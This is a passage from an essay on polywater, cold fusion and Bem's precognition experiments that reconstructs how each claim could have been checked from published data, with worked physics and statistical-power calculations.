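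Chemists knew about carboxylate bands before anyone had heard of polywater, and a review of infrared intensities by Wexler (1967) has a section on them. A reader with the Science paper and a standard table of bands could therefore have proposed an organic salt in the summer of 1969. The proposal would have been tentative, because the carboxylate ranges are wide enough that bands from other substances can fall within them by chance.

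Published reinterpretations came later. Manning and colleagues credit Falk with proposing other explanations for the bands at 1595, 1400 and 1110 in a 1970 review. Gardiner, Mansfield and Willing (1971), in *The spectra of polywater*, named mixtures of carbonates and carboxylates with short carbon chains, which they thought could come from handling the capillaries or from the tissues used to clean optical parts. By August of that year, Leonard (1971), in *Infrared Spectra Interpretations of Clay-Adsorbed Water in Relation to the "Anomalous" Water Controversy*, had listed sulfate, carboxylate and bicarbonate as rival explanations of the polywater bands. Pethica's group had also matched some of the weaker bands to bicarbonate.

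Lippincott's group had checked the literature by comparing polywater's infrared spectrum with a collection of about 100,000 others, as both Slate and Penny report. The group found no match and took this as evidence that the substance was new.

The most likely reason for the failure is that polywater was a mixture. A library of spectra mainly helps identify single compounds, and the combined bands of several salts can form a pattern that matches no entry. Lippincott's later wording allowed for this, since he wrote in 1971 that the spectrum did not belong to "any single known compound". A table of bands for particular chemical groups would have been more useful, because a carboxylate group absorbs at roughly the same frequencies whatever else is in the sample.

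The same report describes a successful search. An unfamiliar spectrum from glass wool, a mass of fine glass fibres, had puzzled Lippincott's laboratory. The staff of Sadtler, which kept a large file of infrared spectra, identified it as sodium trifluoroacetate, a single compound whose spectrum was already on file. The laboratory had used the corresponding acid in unrelated work two years earlier, and enough remained to contaminate samples left in the air.

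A search of published spectra can miss a familiar compound if its form is unusual. When Lippincott's team dissolved sodium bicarbonate in methanol and let it dry, they got a spectrum they did not recognise as standard bicarbonate. After they ground the residue in oil, it gave the standard spectrum. A research agent that searched only for whole spectra could have repeated the 1969 group's mistake of treating the absence of a match as proof of a discovery.

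### Calculations for and against

While experimenters argued about purity, theorists tried to work out whether polywater could exist. They calculated the energy of different arrangements of atoms, because arrangements with lower energy are more stable. Full calculations were too demanding for the computers of 1970, so Leland Allen and Peter Kollman used CNDO/2, a faster approximate method with some values adjusted to fit known molecules. In a 1970 paper in Science, they concluded that rings of water molecules joined by symmetrical hydrogen bonds would be stable and would have the properties reported for polywater.

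Manning and colleagues showed how such an answer could arise. They first used CNDO/2 to compare Lippincott's hexagonal ring, in which each hydrogen atom is 0.115 nanometres from its oxygen neighbours, with six separate water molecules whose bonds they had stretched to the same length. The ring's energy was about 157 kilocalories per mole lower, which made polywater look very stable.

They then compared it with six water molecules in an ice-like ring, whose bonds had the length that the method favours, 0.102 nanometres. In atomic units, the energies were

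*E*(polywater ring) − *E*(ice-like ring) = −119.282 − (−119.393) = 0.111,

or about 70 kilocalories per mole. Now the polywater ring was the less stable of the two. Stretching the bonds of one water molecule that far costs about 30 kilocalories per mole, so stretching six costs about 180, which is more than the ring gained by forming. In the first comparison the separate molecules had stretched bonds as well, so this cost cancelled out.

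The Canadian scientists did not fully trust the second result either. CNDO/2 is adjusted to give water its lowest energy at a bond length of 0.102 nanometres, so it was certain to give a longer bond a higher energy. They concluded that such calculations would remain inconclusive until someone had shown that polywater existed. The same method had produced opposite results, and a checker who reran either comparison would have got the same answer as the original.

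A close reading of Allen and Kollman's work was more informative. Manning and colleagues note that Allen and Kollman had warned against using CNDO/2 for molecules with separated electric charges and then used it for such a molecule. Allen and Kollman had also given the hydrogen atoms on the outside of the ring different bond lengths, which made the ring look more stable, although these atoms would hardly matter in a large sheet of joined rings. In the same year Sabin and colleagues tested Lippincott's structure with three methods that were more rigorous. The results conflicted, but the structure was unstable according to the most sophisticated method.

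Allen and Kollman withdrew their model in 1971. They cited better calculations, which gave symmetrical bonds a much higher energy than ordinary ones. They also cited Lippincott's failure to reproduce his Raman spectra and Deryagin's measurement of a molecular weight of about 180, which did not fit their structure.

### What the new measurements found

Denis Rousseau was a young researcher at the University of Southern California when his supervisor, Sergio Porto, rushed in with the 1969 Science paper. They made polywater and tried to record its Raman spectrum, but the laser burned it to a black char, which would be very strange for pure water. Rousseau also noticed that an early paper by Deryagin had mentioned sodium contamination. He told Slate that few people outside the Soviet Union knew about this because the journal was then published only in Russian.

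Rousseau and Porto published their chemical analysis in Science on 27 March 1970. Their samples were 20 to 60 per cent sodium and also contained potassium, chlorine and other elements, but hardly any silicon. They attributed one of the strongest Raman bands, near 620 cm⁻¹, to the quartz tube. A careful reader might have suspected the tube already, because Lippincott's group had recorded Raman spectra only from samples still inside their capillaries.

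At a meeting at Lehigh University in 1970, Lippincott acknowledged that impurities were a problem in his laboratory and that he had trouble repeating his results. Deryagin said he could not answer for other people's bad results, according to Distillations' *The Rise and Fall of Polywater* (2020). His defence was reasonable up to a point, since contamination in New Jersey samples did not prove that the Moscow samples were contaminated.

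But Deryagin had given 25 of his own samples to another institute of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, whose chemists found them badly contaminated with organic compounds, including fatty substances that also occur in sweat. Time's *Doubts about Polywater* reported in 1970 that the results had appeared in *Khimiya i Zhizn* (Chemistry and Life), a Soviet magazine. Penny dates the analysis to 1968. Once the magazine published the results, a Russian-language literature search could have found direct evidence against the cleanest samples anyone claimed to have. Deryagin conceded that his early specimens might have been impure but maintained that the liquid kept its properties after purification.

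According to Time, the article gave Rousseau the idea for his best-known experiment. In June 1970, by then at Bell Laboratories, he played a hard game of handball, wrung out his T-shirt and evaporated the sweat. The infrared spectrum of the residue was almost identical to polywater's. He published the comparison in Science in January 1971 and pointed to sodium lactate, a salt found in sweat.

A test with heavy water addressed the polymer theory more directly. In heavy water, the hydrogen is deuterium, which has twice the mass. The wavenumber of a simple vibration is

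ν = (1/2π*c*)√(*k*/μ),

where *c* is the speed of light, *k* is the stiffness of the bond and μ is the effective mass of the moving atoms. Deuterium hardly changes *k* but nearly doubles μ for a hydrogen atom moving between two oxygens. If the band at 1595 had come from such an atom, it should have moved to about 1150 in polywater made from heavy water. Rousseau did not see the predicted shift, and two researchers at Tyco Laboratories, Brummer and Entine, also reported in May 1971 that the spectrum stayed the same. The vibrating group in a carboxylate contains no hydrogen, so its bands would be expected to stay where they were.

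Other researchers tried to remove the contamination. Gardiner and colleagues found that no polywater formed if they first steamed the apparatus thoroughly. Robert Davis of Purdue University, who worked with Rousseau, said that people who tried plastic tubes instead of glass also got none. At the Battelle laboratories in Ohio, R. J. Jakobsen's team washed about 500 capillaries 15 times, for a week each time, until the water left no measurable residue. Jakobsen and a colleague had earlier argued that cleaned capillaries produced a genuine form of water. Battelle's *Anomalous Water and Other Polymeric Materials* (1972) concludes instead that most of the material came out of the glass or was residue from the water.

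The critics did not agree on a single contaminant. Manning and colleagues concluded that anomalous water was a silica sol. But their liquid was 99.9 per cent water, so it could not have been close to 40 per cent denser than water, and it may have differed from what other groups had studied. According to a London South Bank University web page, some samples contained only silica, and sweat was very unlikely in the original experiments. Different laboratories had probably collected different impurities. In 1981 Felix Franks, who wrote a history of the affair, still thought nobody had properly explained where so much silica came from.

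The case for polywater weakened despite this uncertainty. Lippincott and Stromberg blamed contaminants in an analysis published in 1971. In a report that August, Lippincott called a polymer extremely unlikely, although he thought nobody had yet convincingly identified the compounds that produced the spectrum. Deryagin gave up the theory two years later, stating in *Nature of "Anomalous Water"* (Derjaguin and Churaev, 1973) that his and Churaev's experiments did not support it. His group had used an electron probe and found silicon or other impurities in even its cleanest samples, according to Physics Today's *Anomalous water* (1973).

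### How far print could go

As with N-rays, the number of publications was a poor guide to whether the finding was real. Deryagin's laboratories produced ten papers on polywater between 1962 and 1966, and scientists worldwide published nearly 100 in 1970 alone, by Slate's count. London South Bank University puts the total for 1962 to 1974 at more than 500. These totals include papers by critics as well as supporters, and many of the theoretical papers were attempts to work out polywater's structure on the assumption that it existed.

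A research agent using only work published by the end of 1969 could have found strong reasons to doubt polywater in the abundance of ordinary water, the results with acetone and the tiny samples. It could also have suggested that the band at 1595 came from an organic salt. But Lippincott's group had published a chemical analysis that found only traces of sodium. Sodium lactate is about a fifth sodium by weight, so a sample made largely of that salt should have contained far more. To keep the salt explanation, the agent would have had to conclude that the published measurement was wrong or did not represent the samples in the spectra, and it could not have determined which from the rest of the paper.

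By the autumn of 1970, an agent that could read Russian would have had much better evidence. Rousseau and Porto's analysis and the Soviet tests of Deryagin's samples together pointed to a specific error, contamination, in both Western and Soviet polywater. The agent could have reached that conclusion from published data alone, but only because chemists had analysed the liquid again.

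## Cold fusion, 1989 to the present

Cold fusion lost most of its scientific audience in about four months, whereas polywater kept its supporters for about ten years. Martin Fleischmann, an electrochemist from the University of Southampton, and Stanley Pons, a chemist at the University of Utah, announced cold fusion at a press conference on 23 March 1989. In fusion, two light atomic nuclei join and release energy. This normally requires temperatures of millions of degrees because nuclei are positively charged and repel one another. Fleischmann and Pons published eight pages of evidence on 10 April in *Electrochemically induced nuclear fusion of deuterium* (1989). By July, John Maddox, the editor of Nature, was ready to dismiss cold fusion as an illusion in the journal's *End of cold fusion in sight* (1989).

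### The cell and the two claims

The cell was a vacuum flask of heavy water. A palladium rod stood in the middle, surrounded by platinum wire wound on a cage of glass rods. An electric current split the heavy water into oxygen, which bubbled off at the platinum, and deuterium, which collected at the palladium. Palladium absorbs large amounts of hydrogen and deuterium. Fleischmann and Pons calculated that their voltages could drive deuterium into the metal as hard as gas at a pressure of more than 10²⁶ atmospheres would. They wondered whether nuclei might sometimes fuse under these conditions.

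One of their claims was that the cells gave off more heat than the electric current could account for, in some cases more than 10 watts per cubic centimetre of palladium for over 120 hours. That adds up to about 4 million joules per cubic centimetre, or hundreds of electronvolts per palladium atom. Chemistry could not explain this heat, if it was real, because a chemical reaction could store about 3 electronvolts at most, as the IBM physicist Richard Garwin pointed out in Nature's *Consensus on cold fusion still elusive* (1989).

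Fleischmann and Pons also claimed to have detected nuclear products: neutrons, gamma rays that the neutrons produced in the surrounding water, and tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. Either claim could be true without the other. A few neutrons would have interested physicists even if the cells produced no useful heat, and a cell could get hot for reasons other than fusion.

### One watt and a trillion neutrons

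Two deuterium nuclei (D) fuse in two main ways, which occur about equally often:

D + D → helium-3 + neutron + 3.27 MeV

D + D → tritium + proton + 4.03 MeV

An MeV is a million electronvolts, or 1.602 × 10⁻¹³ joules. The average reaction therefore releases 3.65 MeV, and one watt, which is one joule per second, requires

1 / (3.65 × 1.602 × 10⁻¹³) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹² reactions per second.

Half of these produce a neutron, so each watt should come with about 850 billion neutrons a second.

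The paper gives both heat and neutrons at the same current density for one size of rod, 4 millimetres thick and 10 centimetres long. The excess heat was 1.751 watts, which implies about 1.5 trillion neutrons a second. Fleischmann and Pons reported about 40,000, too few by a factor of nearly 40 million. Charles Barnes, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), recalled in Engineering & Science's *Quest for Fusion* (1989) that neutrons at the full rate would have set off his laboratory's radiation alarms at once. He also noted that Pons and Fleischmann had survived.

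The authors printed a similar comparison themselves and concluded that most of the heat came from a "hitherto unknown nuclear process". The calculation rules out ordinary deuterium fusion as the source of the heat, but leaves open whether the heat measurement was wrong or the physics was new.

Earlier theory made new physics look very unlikely. *Doubts Grow as Many Attempts at Cold Fusion Fail* (Physics Today, June 1989) cites a 1986 calculation by Van Siclen and Jones that the two nuclei in a deuterium molecule would fuse at a rate of about 10⁻⁷⁰ per second. The heat reported in Utah would have required a rate of about 10⁻¹⁰ per second for each pair of nuclei. A corrected calculation in the spring of 1989 raised the theoretical rate more than a millionfold, but it was still too low by over fifty powers of ten. The enormous pressure that Fleischmann and Pons had calculated did not close the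 gap, because deuterium nuclei normally sit farther apart in palladium than in a deuterium molecule.

Even the claimed 40,000 neutrons a second were doubtful. By the paper's own figures, the counter registered only about one neutron in 400,000, so the claimed rate amounted to one count every ten seconds. Fleischmann and Pons had measured the background 50 metres away. Ronald Ballinger of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) told a congressional committee on 26 April that the neutron and tritium levels were both consistent with natural background (Ballinger, 1989, *Comments on "Cold Fusion"*). The corrected tritium signal was 50 to 100 disintegrations a minute per millilitre. *Measurement and Analysis of Neutron and Gamma Ray Emission Rates* (Albagli, Ballinger and colleagues, 1989) later reported about 100 in unused heavy water. Electrolysis also tends to leave tritium behind in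 the liquid, although Fleischmann and Pons had seen little build-up in a comparison cell with a platinum cathode.

### The gamma-ray peak

The gamma rays were the most specific evidence for fusion. A neutron from deuterium fusion slows down in water until a hydrogen nucleus captures it, which releases a 2.224 MeV gamma ray. Fleischmann and Pons held a sodium iodide detector over the water bath and published a graph with a single sharp peak near 2.2 MeV.

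Careful reading could catch some mistakes in this part of the paper. One equation gave the gamma ray's energy as 2.5 MeV, although the graph showed the peak near 2.2. The text placed the background measurement 10 metres away, while the caption placed it 5 metres away. An erratum corrected both. It also divided the graph's scale by 25, lowering the top of the axis from 25,000 counts to 1,000, and changed the measuring time from 48 hours to 10.

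Ten days after Fleischmann and Pons's paper appeared, David Bailey, a physicist at the University of Toronto, suggested in *Gammas from Cold Nuclear Fusion* (1989) that the peak could have come from radon, a gas commonly found in buildings. Radon decays through several steps to bismuth-214, which emits a gamma ray of 2.204 MeV. A colleague of Bailey's had pointed out that the printed peak stood at 2.204 on Fleischmann and Pons's own scale, not at 2.224. Bailey scaled up the radon signal from his own laboratory and estimated that a typical sodium iodide detector would record about 0.06 counts a second from the 2.204 MeV line. Fleischmann and Pons had reported about 0.1. As a test, he proposed looking for another bismuth-214 gamma ray at 1.764 MeV, which should appear about three times as strongly.

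Richard Petrasso and colleagues at MIT published a more detailed criticism in Nature in May, based on the peak's width, its position and the features around it. Albagli and colleagues, a group that included Petrasso, restated the criticism in July.

A sodium iodide detector blurs every gamma line, so it cannot record a peak narrower than that blur. At 2.2 MeV the blur should be 4 to 5 per cent of the energy, or about 100 thousand electronvolts (keV), but the printed peak was only about 2.5 per cent wide, or 55 keV.

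A real gamma line also leaves a trail of weaker signals. Some gamma rays bounce off an electron in the crystal and escape, leaving only part of their energy behind. The most that a gamma ray of energy *E* can give to an electron this way is

*E* / (1 + *mc*²/2*E*),

where *mc*², the energy equivalent of the electron's mass, is 0.511 MeV. For a 2.224 MeV gamma ray the limit is 1.99 MeV. The counts should therefore drop steeply there, at what physicists call the Compton edge. The MIT group saw no such edge in the printed graph. The axis was labelled only from 2.0 to 2.4 MeV, so the edge would have fallen near the end of the plot, and Garwin in Nature had already complained that the authors did not show the full spectrum.

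Several natural gamma lines lie near 2.2 MeV, so a measurement there should have shown a background about as high as the peak itself. The published background was much lower, so the MIT group concluded that the peak probably did not lie at 2.2 MeV. The group also concluded that the peak was an artefact of the instrument.

The MIT group's criticism of the peak's shape conflicts with Bailey's explanation that the peak came from radon. A radon line would have had the same normal width and a similar Compton edge, so if the MIT group was right, the printed peak was not radon either. Bailey and the MIT group both rejected the graph as evidence of neutrons.

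Fleischmann, Pons and their co-workers replied in Nature in June with a full spectrum, which they said came from a cell producing 1.7 to 1.8 watts of excess heat. They now placed the peak at 2.496 MeV and could not name a nuclear process that would produce it. The MIT group replied that they had misidentified a familiar background line, from thallium-208 at 2.61 MeV. Placing that line at 2.61 MeV moved the peak to about 2.8 MeV. A gamma ray also could not produce a peak of that shape, and the MIT group attributed it to a fault in the instrument's upper channels.

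The reply supplied better evidence against the claim than the original paper did. It included spectra taken over the cell and over a sink 5 metres away, and the two were practically the same at 2.22 MeV. The MIT researchers had put a neutron source of known strength in water and measured how much it raised the gamma count. From this they calculated that the Utah cell could have emitted no more than about 400 neutrons a second, a hundredth of the published figure.

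Marvin Hawkins, the graduate student whose name the original paper had left off, objected that the MIT group had used a spectrum from a news broadcast. According to New Energy Times' *On the Allegations of Fraud Against Pons and Fleischmann*, he said that the spectrum had not come from the Utah group's laboratory. The argument about the peak's width did not depend on the broadcast spectrum, since the printed peak was too narrow by the standards of published work on sodium iodide detectors and of MIT's own measurements. The limit of 400 neutrons relied on the Utah group's published spectra and MIT's calibration.

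The director of MIT's fusion centre accused Fleischmann and Pons of fraud in April. At a meeting in Los Angeles in May, the two said they no longer had confidence in their neutron results. New Energy Times quotes Robert Adair, who served on a Utah oversight committee, as saying that their recalibration was not dishonest but that the whole measurement was, in Fleischmann's word, "rubbish". Petrasso, who had believed the fraud accusation for a while, said two years later that they "probably believed in what they were doing".

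### Recalculating the heat

Losing the gamma rays did not dispose of the heat, which was the claim Fleischmann and Pons cared about most and knew most about. They worked it out from temperature. A cell in a water bath settles at a steady temperature when it loses heat as fast as it produces it, so in simplified form

excess heat = *k*(*T*<sub>cell</sub> − *T*<sub>bath</sub>) − *I*(*V* − 1.54).

Here *I* is the current, *V* is the voltage, and *k* is the rate at which the flask leaks heat, which the authors measured with an electric heater. They subtracted 1.54 volts because the corresponding part of the electrical power splits the heavy water, and its energy leaves the cell with the gas.

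The paper gave neither the temperatures nor the voltages, but a reader could calculate the voltages. The rod that produced 1.751 watts of excess heat carried 64 milliamps per square centimetre over a surface of about 12.6 square centimetres, or 0.80 amps. The paper gave the excess as 45 per cent of the total power supplied, so that power was about 3.9 watts and the voltage was about 4.8 volts.

The paper also gave a much higher figure for the same rod, 438 per cent. The authors divided the excess heat by the power the cell would have used at 0.5 volts if a different reaction had taken place at the platinum wire. Their own measurements had shown that this was not the main reaction in their cells. According to AIP, Nathan Lewis, the chemist who led Caltech's calorimetry, thought 0.5 volts was about six times too low. Repeating this calculation for the rest of the column reveals two errors.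 The paper printed 286 and 1,224 per cent instead of about 143 and 304, and the erratum changed them to 143 and 308.

The MIT group used the published numbers to check whether recombination could explain the reported excess heat. If the deuterium and oxygen recombined inside the cell instead of escaping, they would release the energy subtracted in the original calculation, and it would look like excess heat. The table compares the reported excess with the most that recombination could supply, using MIT's figure of 1.53 volts.

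| Rod diameter | Current (mA per cm²) | Reported excess heat (W) | Most heat from recombination (W) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mm | 8 | 0.0075 | 0.038 | 0.20 |
| 1 mm | 64 | 0.079 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| 1 mm | 512 | 0.654 | 2.46 | 0.27 |
| 2 mm | 8 | 0.036 | 0.077 | 0.47 |
| 2 mm | 64 | 0.493 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| 2 mm | 512 | 3.02 | 4.92 | 0.61 |
| 4 mm | 8 | 0.153 | 0.154 | 0.99 |
| 4 mm | 64 | 1.751 | 1.23 | 1.42 |
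| 4 mm | 512 | 26.8 | 9.84 | 2.72 |

In seven of the nine cases, recombination could in principle account for all the excess. Albagli and colleagues thought the difference in the 1.751-watt case might fall within the errors of such measurements. They objected to the 26.8-watt figure because it was scaled up from a rod only 1.25 centimetres long to one of 10 centimetres. The objection is fair, since the measured heat must have been nearer 3.4 watts, but the discrepancy remains because the current and the possible recombination would shrink in the same proportion.

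Fleischmann and Pons also had an answer to the other seven cases. They wrote that in long experiments their cells had needed as much added heavy water as they would if all the gas escaped. Gas that recombines turns back into heavy water, so a cell with a lot of recombination needs less topping up. For the 2-millimetre rod at 64 milliamps, recombination would have had to return four fifths of the gas, which should have been easy to notice. But they gave no measurements of the water they added, so a reader could not check their answer.

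### The experiments at Caltech, MIT and Harwell

To test the claim further, critics had to build cells. Caltech's first attempts, on 24 March, relied on a newspaper story and used the wrong electrolyte. The team received a faxed copy of the paper about a week later. A student then read in Fleischmann's older publications that he used to bake his palladium in a vacuum and briefly reverse the current before starting. The team adopted both steps and ran one set of cells for more than 450 hours.

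In late April the Caltech chemists copied the Utah cell. They worked out its dimensions from photographs in the Los Angeles Times, using Pons's finger for scale, and studied videotapes of local television to see where he had put his thermometers. Fleischmann and Pons had relied on gas bubbles to stir the liquid. The Caltech chemists put thermometers at several points in their copy and found that the temperature varied despite the bubbling. A small error in temperature matters a great deal in this kind of measurement. In MIT's first, rougher apparatus, a reading one degree too high would have added 0.2 watts to the measured heat.

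In August 1989, the Caltech group published *Searches for low-temperature nuclear fusion of deuterium in palladium*, which reported no excess heat, neutrons, gamma rays, tritium or helium. In November it published *Analysis of the published calorimetric evidence for electrochemical fusion of deuterium*, which estimated the raw data behind the Utah claims and described several ways open cells can give misleading results. Scientific American's *It's Not Cold Fusion... But It's Something* accepts MIT's criticism of the gamma-ray evidence but says that Caltech's Lewis based his criticism on wrong guesses and never published it in a peer-reviewed journal. Lewis did publish it, as he co-wrote the November paper, which appeared in Science. The charge of wrong guesses has some merit, because a copy of a cell made from photographs can show that the design is prone to an error but not that the original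 cell had it.

Researchers at MIT built a matched pair of cells, one with heavy water and one with ordinary water, and ran them for about 200 hours. An automatic heater kept each cell at about 46 °C and would have used less power if the cell had begun to produce its own heat. The researchers saw no significant difference between the two cells. They could detect changes of about 40 milliwatts, only about half the 79 milliwatts that Fleischmann and Pons had claimed for rods of this size. The heater power also drifted as the cells lost liquid. The researchers corrected for this by subtracting a straight line, which could have hidden a slow, steady rise in heat. The neutron measurements were much clearer, because neutrons at the claimed rate would have raised the counts to at least 40 times the background, and the counts did not rise.

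Harwell, the British atomic energy laboratory, reported disappointing results in the spring. In its final paper, published in *Nature* that November, David Williams and colleagues described tests with three designs of calorimeter and a wide range of materials. They found no sign of fusion but identified several sources of false signals, including calibration errors and noise in neutron counters. In *Calorimetric investigation of deuterated palladium electrodes*, a US Army laboratory compared palladium in heavy water with control cells and found that the heat coming out matched the power going in.

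Some laboratories did see excess heat. Two groups at Texas A&M University reported 10 to 25 per cent more energy out than in, and Robert Huggins's group at Stanford found heat with heavy water but not with ordinary water, which seemed a good control. But Walter Meyerhof, also at Stanford, calculated that uneven temperatures could produce the same pattern. In his abstract for a May meeting in Baltimore, he explained that deuterium releases more heat at the palladium surface than ordinary hydrogen does, so a badly placed thermometer would give a bigger error in heavy water.

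Nobody showed which of these errors, if any, had occurred in Utah. Doing so would have required the group's original temperature records or access to its cells. In July, Maddox suggested that Fleischmann and Pons make their data generally available. Four American and Canadian scientists later reviewed the university's work and reported finding evidence of excess heat but no proof that it came from fusion, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Review Panel Finds No Proof of Cold Fusion*.

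### Fusion without neutrons

Defenders argued that the missing neutrons were not a problem, because an unknown process need not produce any. Chemists at Utah proposed that two deuterium nuclei formed helium-4 and passed the energy, 23.8 MeV, to the palladium as heat. Deuterium fusion is known to produce helium-4, but normally in only about one reaction in ten million, and a gamma ray carries off almost all the energy.

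In April, Garwin objected that a new way of making helium-4 would add to the usual reactions without stopping them. To leave so few neutrons, it would have to happen millions of times faster than those reactions, which are already about as fast as a nuclear process can be.

Bailey considered a wider range of processes, including ones that produce fast charged particles, such as protons or helium nuclei, but no neutrons. These particles would strike palladium nuclei in the metal, and the nuclei would emit gamma rays of known energies. Using measurements from the 1950s, he calculated that one watt from the tritium reaction would produce about 150,000 such gamma rays a second. If the process made helium-4 that recoiled against the palladium, one watt would produce about 10 million a second. An ordinary detector could therefore pick up the gamma rays from a process producing only a few thousandths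 of a watt.

This leaves only processes in which the energy spreads through the metal without any fast particle. Bailey acknowledged that possibility and said that the mechanism would be unknown. Such a process would still produce helium, about 260 billion atoms a second at one watt, and helium hardly moves through palladium. The MIT group had one of its rods melted and analysed by a method that could detect about 400 billion atoms per cubic centimetre, less than two seconds' production at one watt. The analysis detected no helium above background, but that rod had not produced excess heat, so a defender could say that it had never worked. Utah chemists reported helium in the gas from their cells, where contamination is a serious problem because ordinary air contains about five parts per million of helium.

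The reply about an unknown process is therefore hard to refute completely, but it weakens the original case. Fleischmann and Pons had offered neutrons and tritium as evidence of fusion. Without that evidence, the argument for a nuclear process depended on the heat being real and too large for chemistry, and Maddox thought nobody would have taken heat alone as proof. EPRI's *Development of Advanced Concepts for Nuclear Processes in Deuterated Metals*, a 1990s report for the electricity industry, did make that argument from heat, attributing it to a nuclear reaction "of some as yet undetermined nature".

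By the end of April 1989, a research agent with the paper, Bailey's note and standard nuclear data could have shown that known fusion reactions did not produce the heat and that the peak was poor evidence of neutrons. It could also have found the two wrong percentages and traced the largest figures to the assumed 0.5 volts. It could not have explained why the cells seemed hot. It would also have had to deal with unreliable information. Ballinger complained that scientists were getting experimental details from the Wall Street Journal, and the Caltech group spent a night casting palladium because of a false rumour that the rods had to be cast.

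### Official reviews and later experiments

The US Department of Energy's laboratories spent about $1 million a month for three or four months trying to repeat the Utah work, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Advisers Urge Halting Federal ‘Cold Fusion’ Research*. An expert panel visited six laboratories and published its final report, the Energy Research Advisory Board's *Cold Fusion Research*, in November 1989. According to ARPA-E's *Review of 1989 and 2004 DOE Reports* (2021), the panel found no convincing evidence linking the heat to a nuclear process. It advised against special funding or a research centre, but thought that some puzzling questions about the heat deserved further work. The panel's conclusion was that the case was unproven, and it does not identify an error in the Utah measurements.

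In March 1990, Salamon, Wrenn and colleagues published more direct evidence in *Limits on the emission of neutrons, γ-rays, electrons and protons*. They had monitored Pons and Fleischmann's own cells and set upper limits on the cells' radiation. They calculated that hydrogen in the surrounding water would capture about 62 per cent of the neutrons from one of the cells, so fusion on any useful scale would have produced a strong gamma line at the disputed energy. Steven Jones of Brigham Young University, who had claimed to see a few neutrons from a different kind of cell, also searched for radiation from palladium cells of the Utah type. *Search for Neutron, Gamma and X-Ray Emissions from Pd/LiOD Electrolytic Cells* (Jones, Jones and colleagues) reported none.

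Some researchers kept working on cold fusion, usually under the name "low energy nuclear reactions", and in late 2003 a group of them asked the Department of Energy to review the evidence again. According to the department's *Report of the Review of Low Energy Nuclear Reactions* (2004), the reviewers split about evenly on whether the evidence for excess heat was compelling. Two thirds did not find the evidence for nuclear reactions conclusive, and one reviewer was fully convinced. The report reached much the same conclusion as the 1989 panel and supported funding for individual, well-designed experiments.

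Google later paid for a new search by several universities and laboratories. Their paper in Nature, *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion* (2019), reported no evidence of the effect, although the work produced new knowledge about metals that contain a lot of hydrogen. The search could not exclude every possible set of conditions, but it showed that a well-funded group that was willing to find cold fusion could not produce it thirty years after the original claim.

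In August 2025 Curtis Berlinguette of the University of British Columbia, who had worked on the Google project, and his colleagues published a positive result in Nature. They fired deuterium ions into a palladium target, which causes a small amount of ordinary fusion. When they used an electrochemical cell to load more deuterium into the metal from the other side, the fusion rate, measured by counting neutrons, rose by about 15 per cent. This supports one part of the 1989 idea, that electrochemistry can pack a metal with enough deuterium to affect how often nuclei fuse, but not the claims that fusion starts without a beam or can heat a flask of water. The device used far more energy than it released.

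## Psychology findings that failed to replicate

Critics of cold fusion could check the claim against nuclear physics, which predicts how many neutrons a watt of fusion should produce. Psychology has few laws that exact. Most of its findings are averages from samples of people, and the usual evidence for them is a statistically significant result. A result usually counts as significant if data at least that extreme would occur less than 5 per cent of the time when there is no effect. Because people vary, even an honestly conducted experiment can miss a real effect or produce a significant result when there is none.

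A reader can, however, check whether the published statistics are plausible. This check may cast doubt on a whole literature, support a judgment about one effect, or prove that a printed number is wrong. These conclusions need different evidence, because a biased literature can contain a real effect and a paper with a misprint can still be right about its main finding.

### Bem's precognition experiments

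Early in 2011 a leading journal, the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, published evidence that people can sense the future. *Feeling the Future* (Bem, 2011) reported nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants. Daryl Bem, a well-known social psychologist at Cornell University, had taken standard experiments and reversed the order of events. In one, 100 students guessed which of two curtains on a screen hid a picture, and the computer chose the side only after they had guessed. They were right 53.1 per cent of the time when the picture was erotic and 49.8 per cent of the time when it was not, compared with 50 per cent by chance. In another, students took a memory test and then practised some of the words. On the test, they had remembered more of the words they later practised.

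The literature check gave an immediate reason for doubt, since nothing in physics explains how a later event could affect an earlier guess. Bem acknowledged this and cited a survey in which 34 per cent of psychologists called such phenomena impossible. He argued that the lack of a theory justified demanding strong evidence, but not dismissing the evidence unseen. Lee Ross, one of the journal's reviewers, did not believe in precognition, but he later said in Pocket's *Daryl Bem Proved ESP Is Real* that the analysis was of the kind psychologists normally accepted. Readers who trusted those standards had to choose between believing Bem and doubting a good deal of other psychology.

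A reading check raised some questions. Bem wrote that he had set a minimum of 100 participants for every experiment, but the ninth had only 50. Forty of the curtain sessions used erotic, negative and neutral pictures, while the other sixty used erotic pictures and pleasant ones. He also wrote that the research had needed extensive pilot testing, in which psychologists try out and discard many procedures. He described a few results he had left out, including a small experiment that found nothing, but didn't say how many pilot studies there had been.

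Eric-Jan Wagenmakers, a methodologist at the University of Amsterdam, wrote a rebuttal that the journal published with the article. He objected that Bem had not clearly separated exploring the data from testing predictions. Bem used several kinds of picture, for example, so he could have found "precognition" of neutral, negative or romantic images instead of erotic ones. Each extra comparison makes it more likely that some result will be significant by chance. This was a reason to distrust the evidence, but readers could not tell from the article which comparisons Bem had planned.

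### Too many successes

Another objection used only the printed results. It relies on statistical power, the probability that a study finds a significant result if the effect is real and of a given size. Psychologists often express that size as *d*, the average effect divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much people differ from one another. For the kind of test Bem used, power is approximately

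power ≈ Φ(*d*√*N* − 1.645),

where *N* is the number of participants and Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. The number 1.645 comes from the 5 per cent threshold for a test in one direction. Bem had planned for *d* = 0.25 and *N* = 100, which gives Φ(0.855), or 80 per cent, the figure in his article. Even if he was right about precognition, therefore, about one experiment in five of that size should have failed.

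Most of the effects he reported were smaller than 0.25. The average across his ten main tests, weighted by the number of participants, was about 0.19. The last column of the table shows the power of each test if the true effect was that size in every test.

| Bem's test | Participants | Reported *d* | Significant | Power if *d* is 0.19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Finding erotic pictures | 100 | 0.25 | Yes | 60% |
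| 2. Avoiding negative pictures | 150 | 0.20 | Yes | 75% |
| 3. Reacting faster before a matching word | 97 | 0.26 | Yes | 59% |
| 4. The same, with words chosen to suit each picture | 99 | 0.23 | Yes | 60% |
| 5. Getting used to negative pictures in advance | 100 | 0.22 | Yes | 60% |
| 6. The same, repeated | 150 | 0.15 | Yes | 75% |
| 6. The same, with erotic pictures | 150 | 0.14 | Yes | 75% |
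| 7. Getting bored with pictures in advance | 200 | 0.09 | No | 85% |
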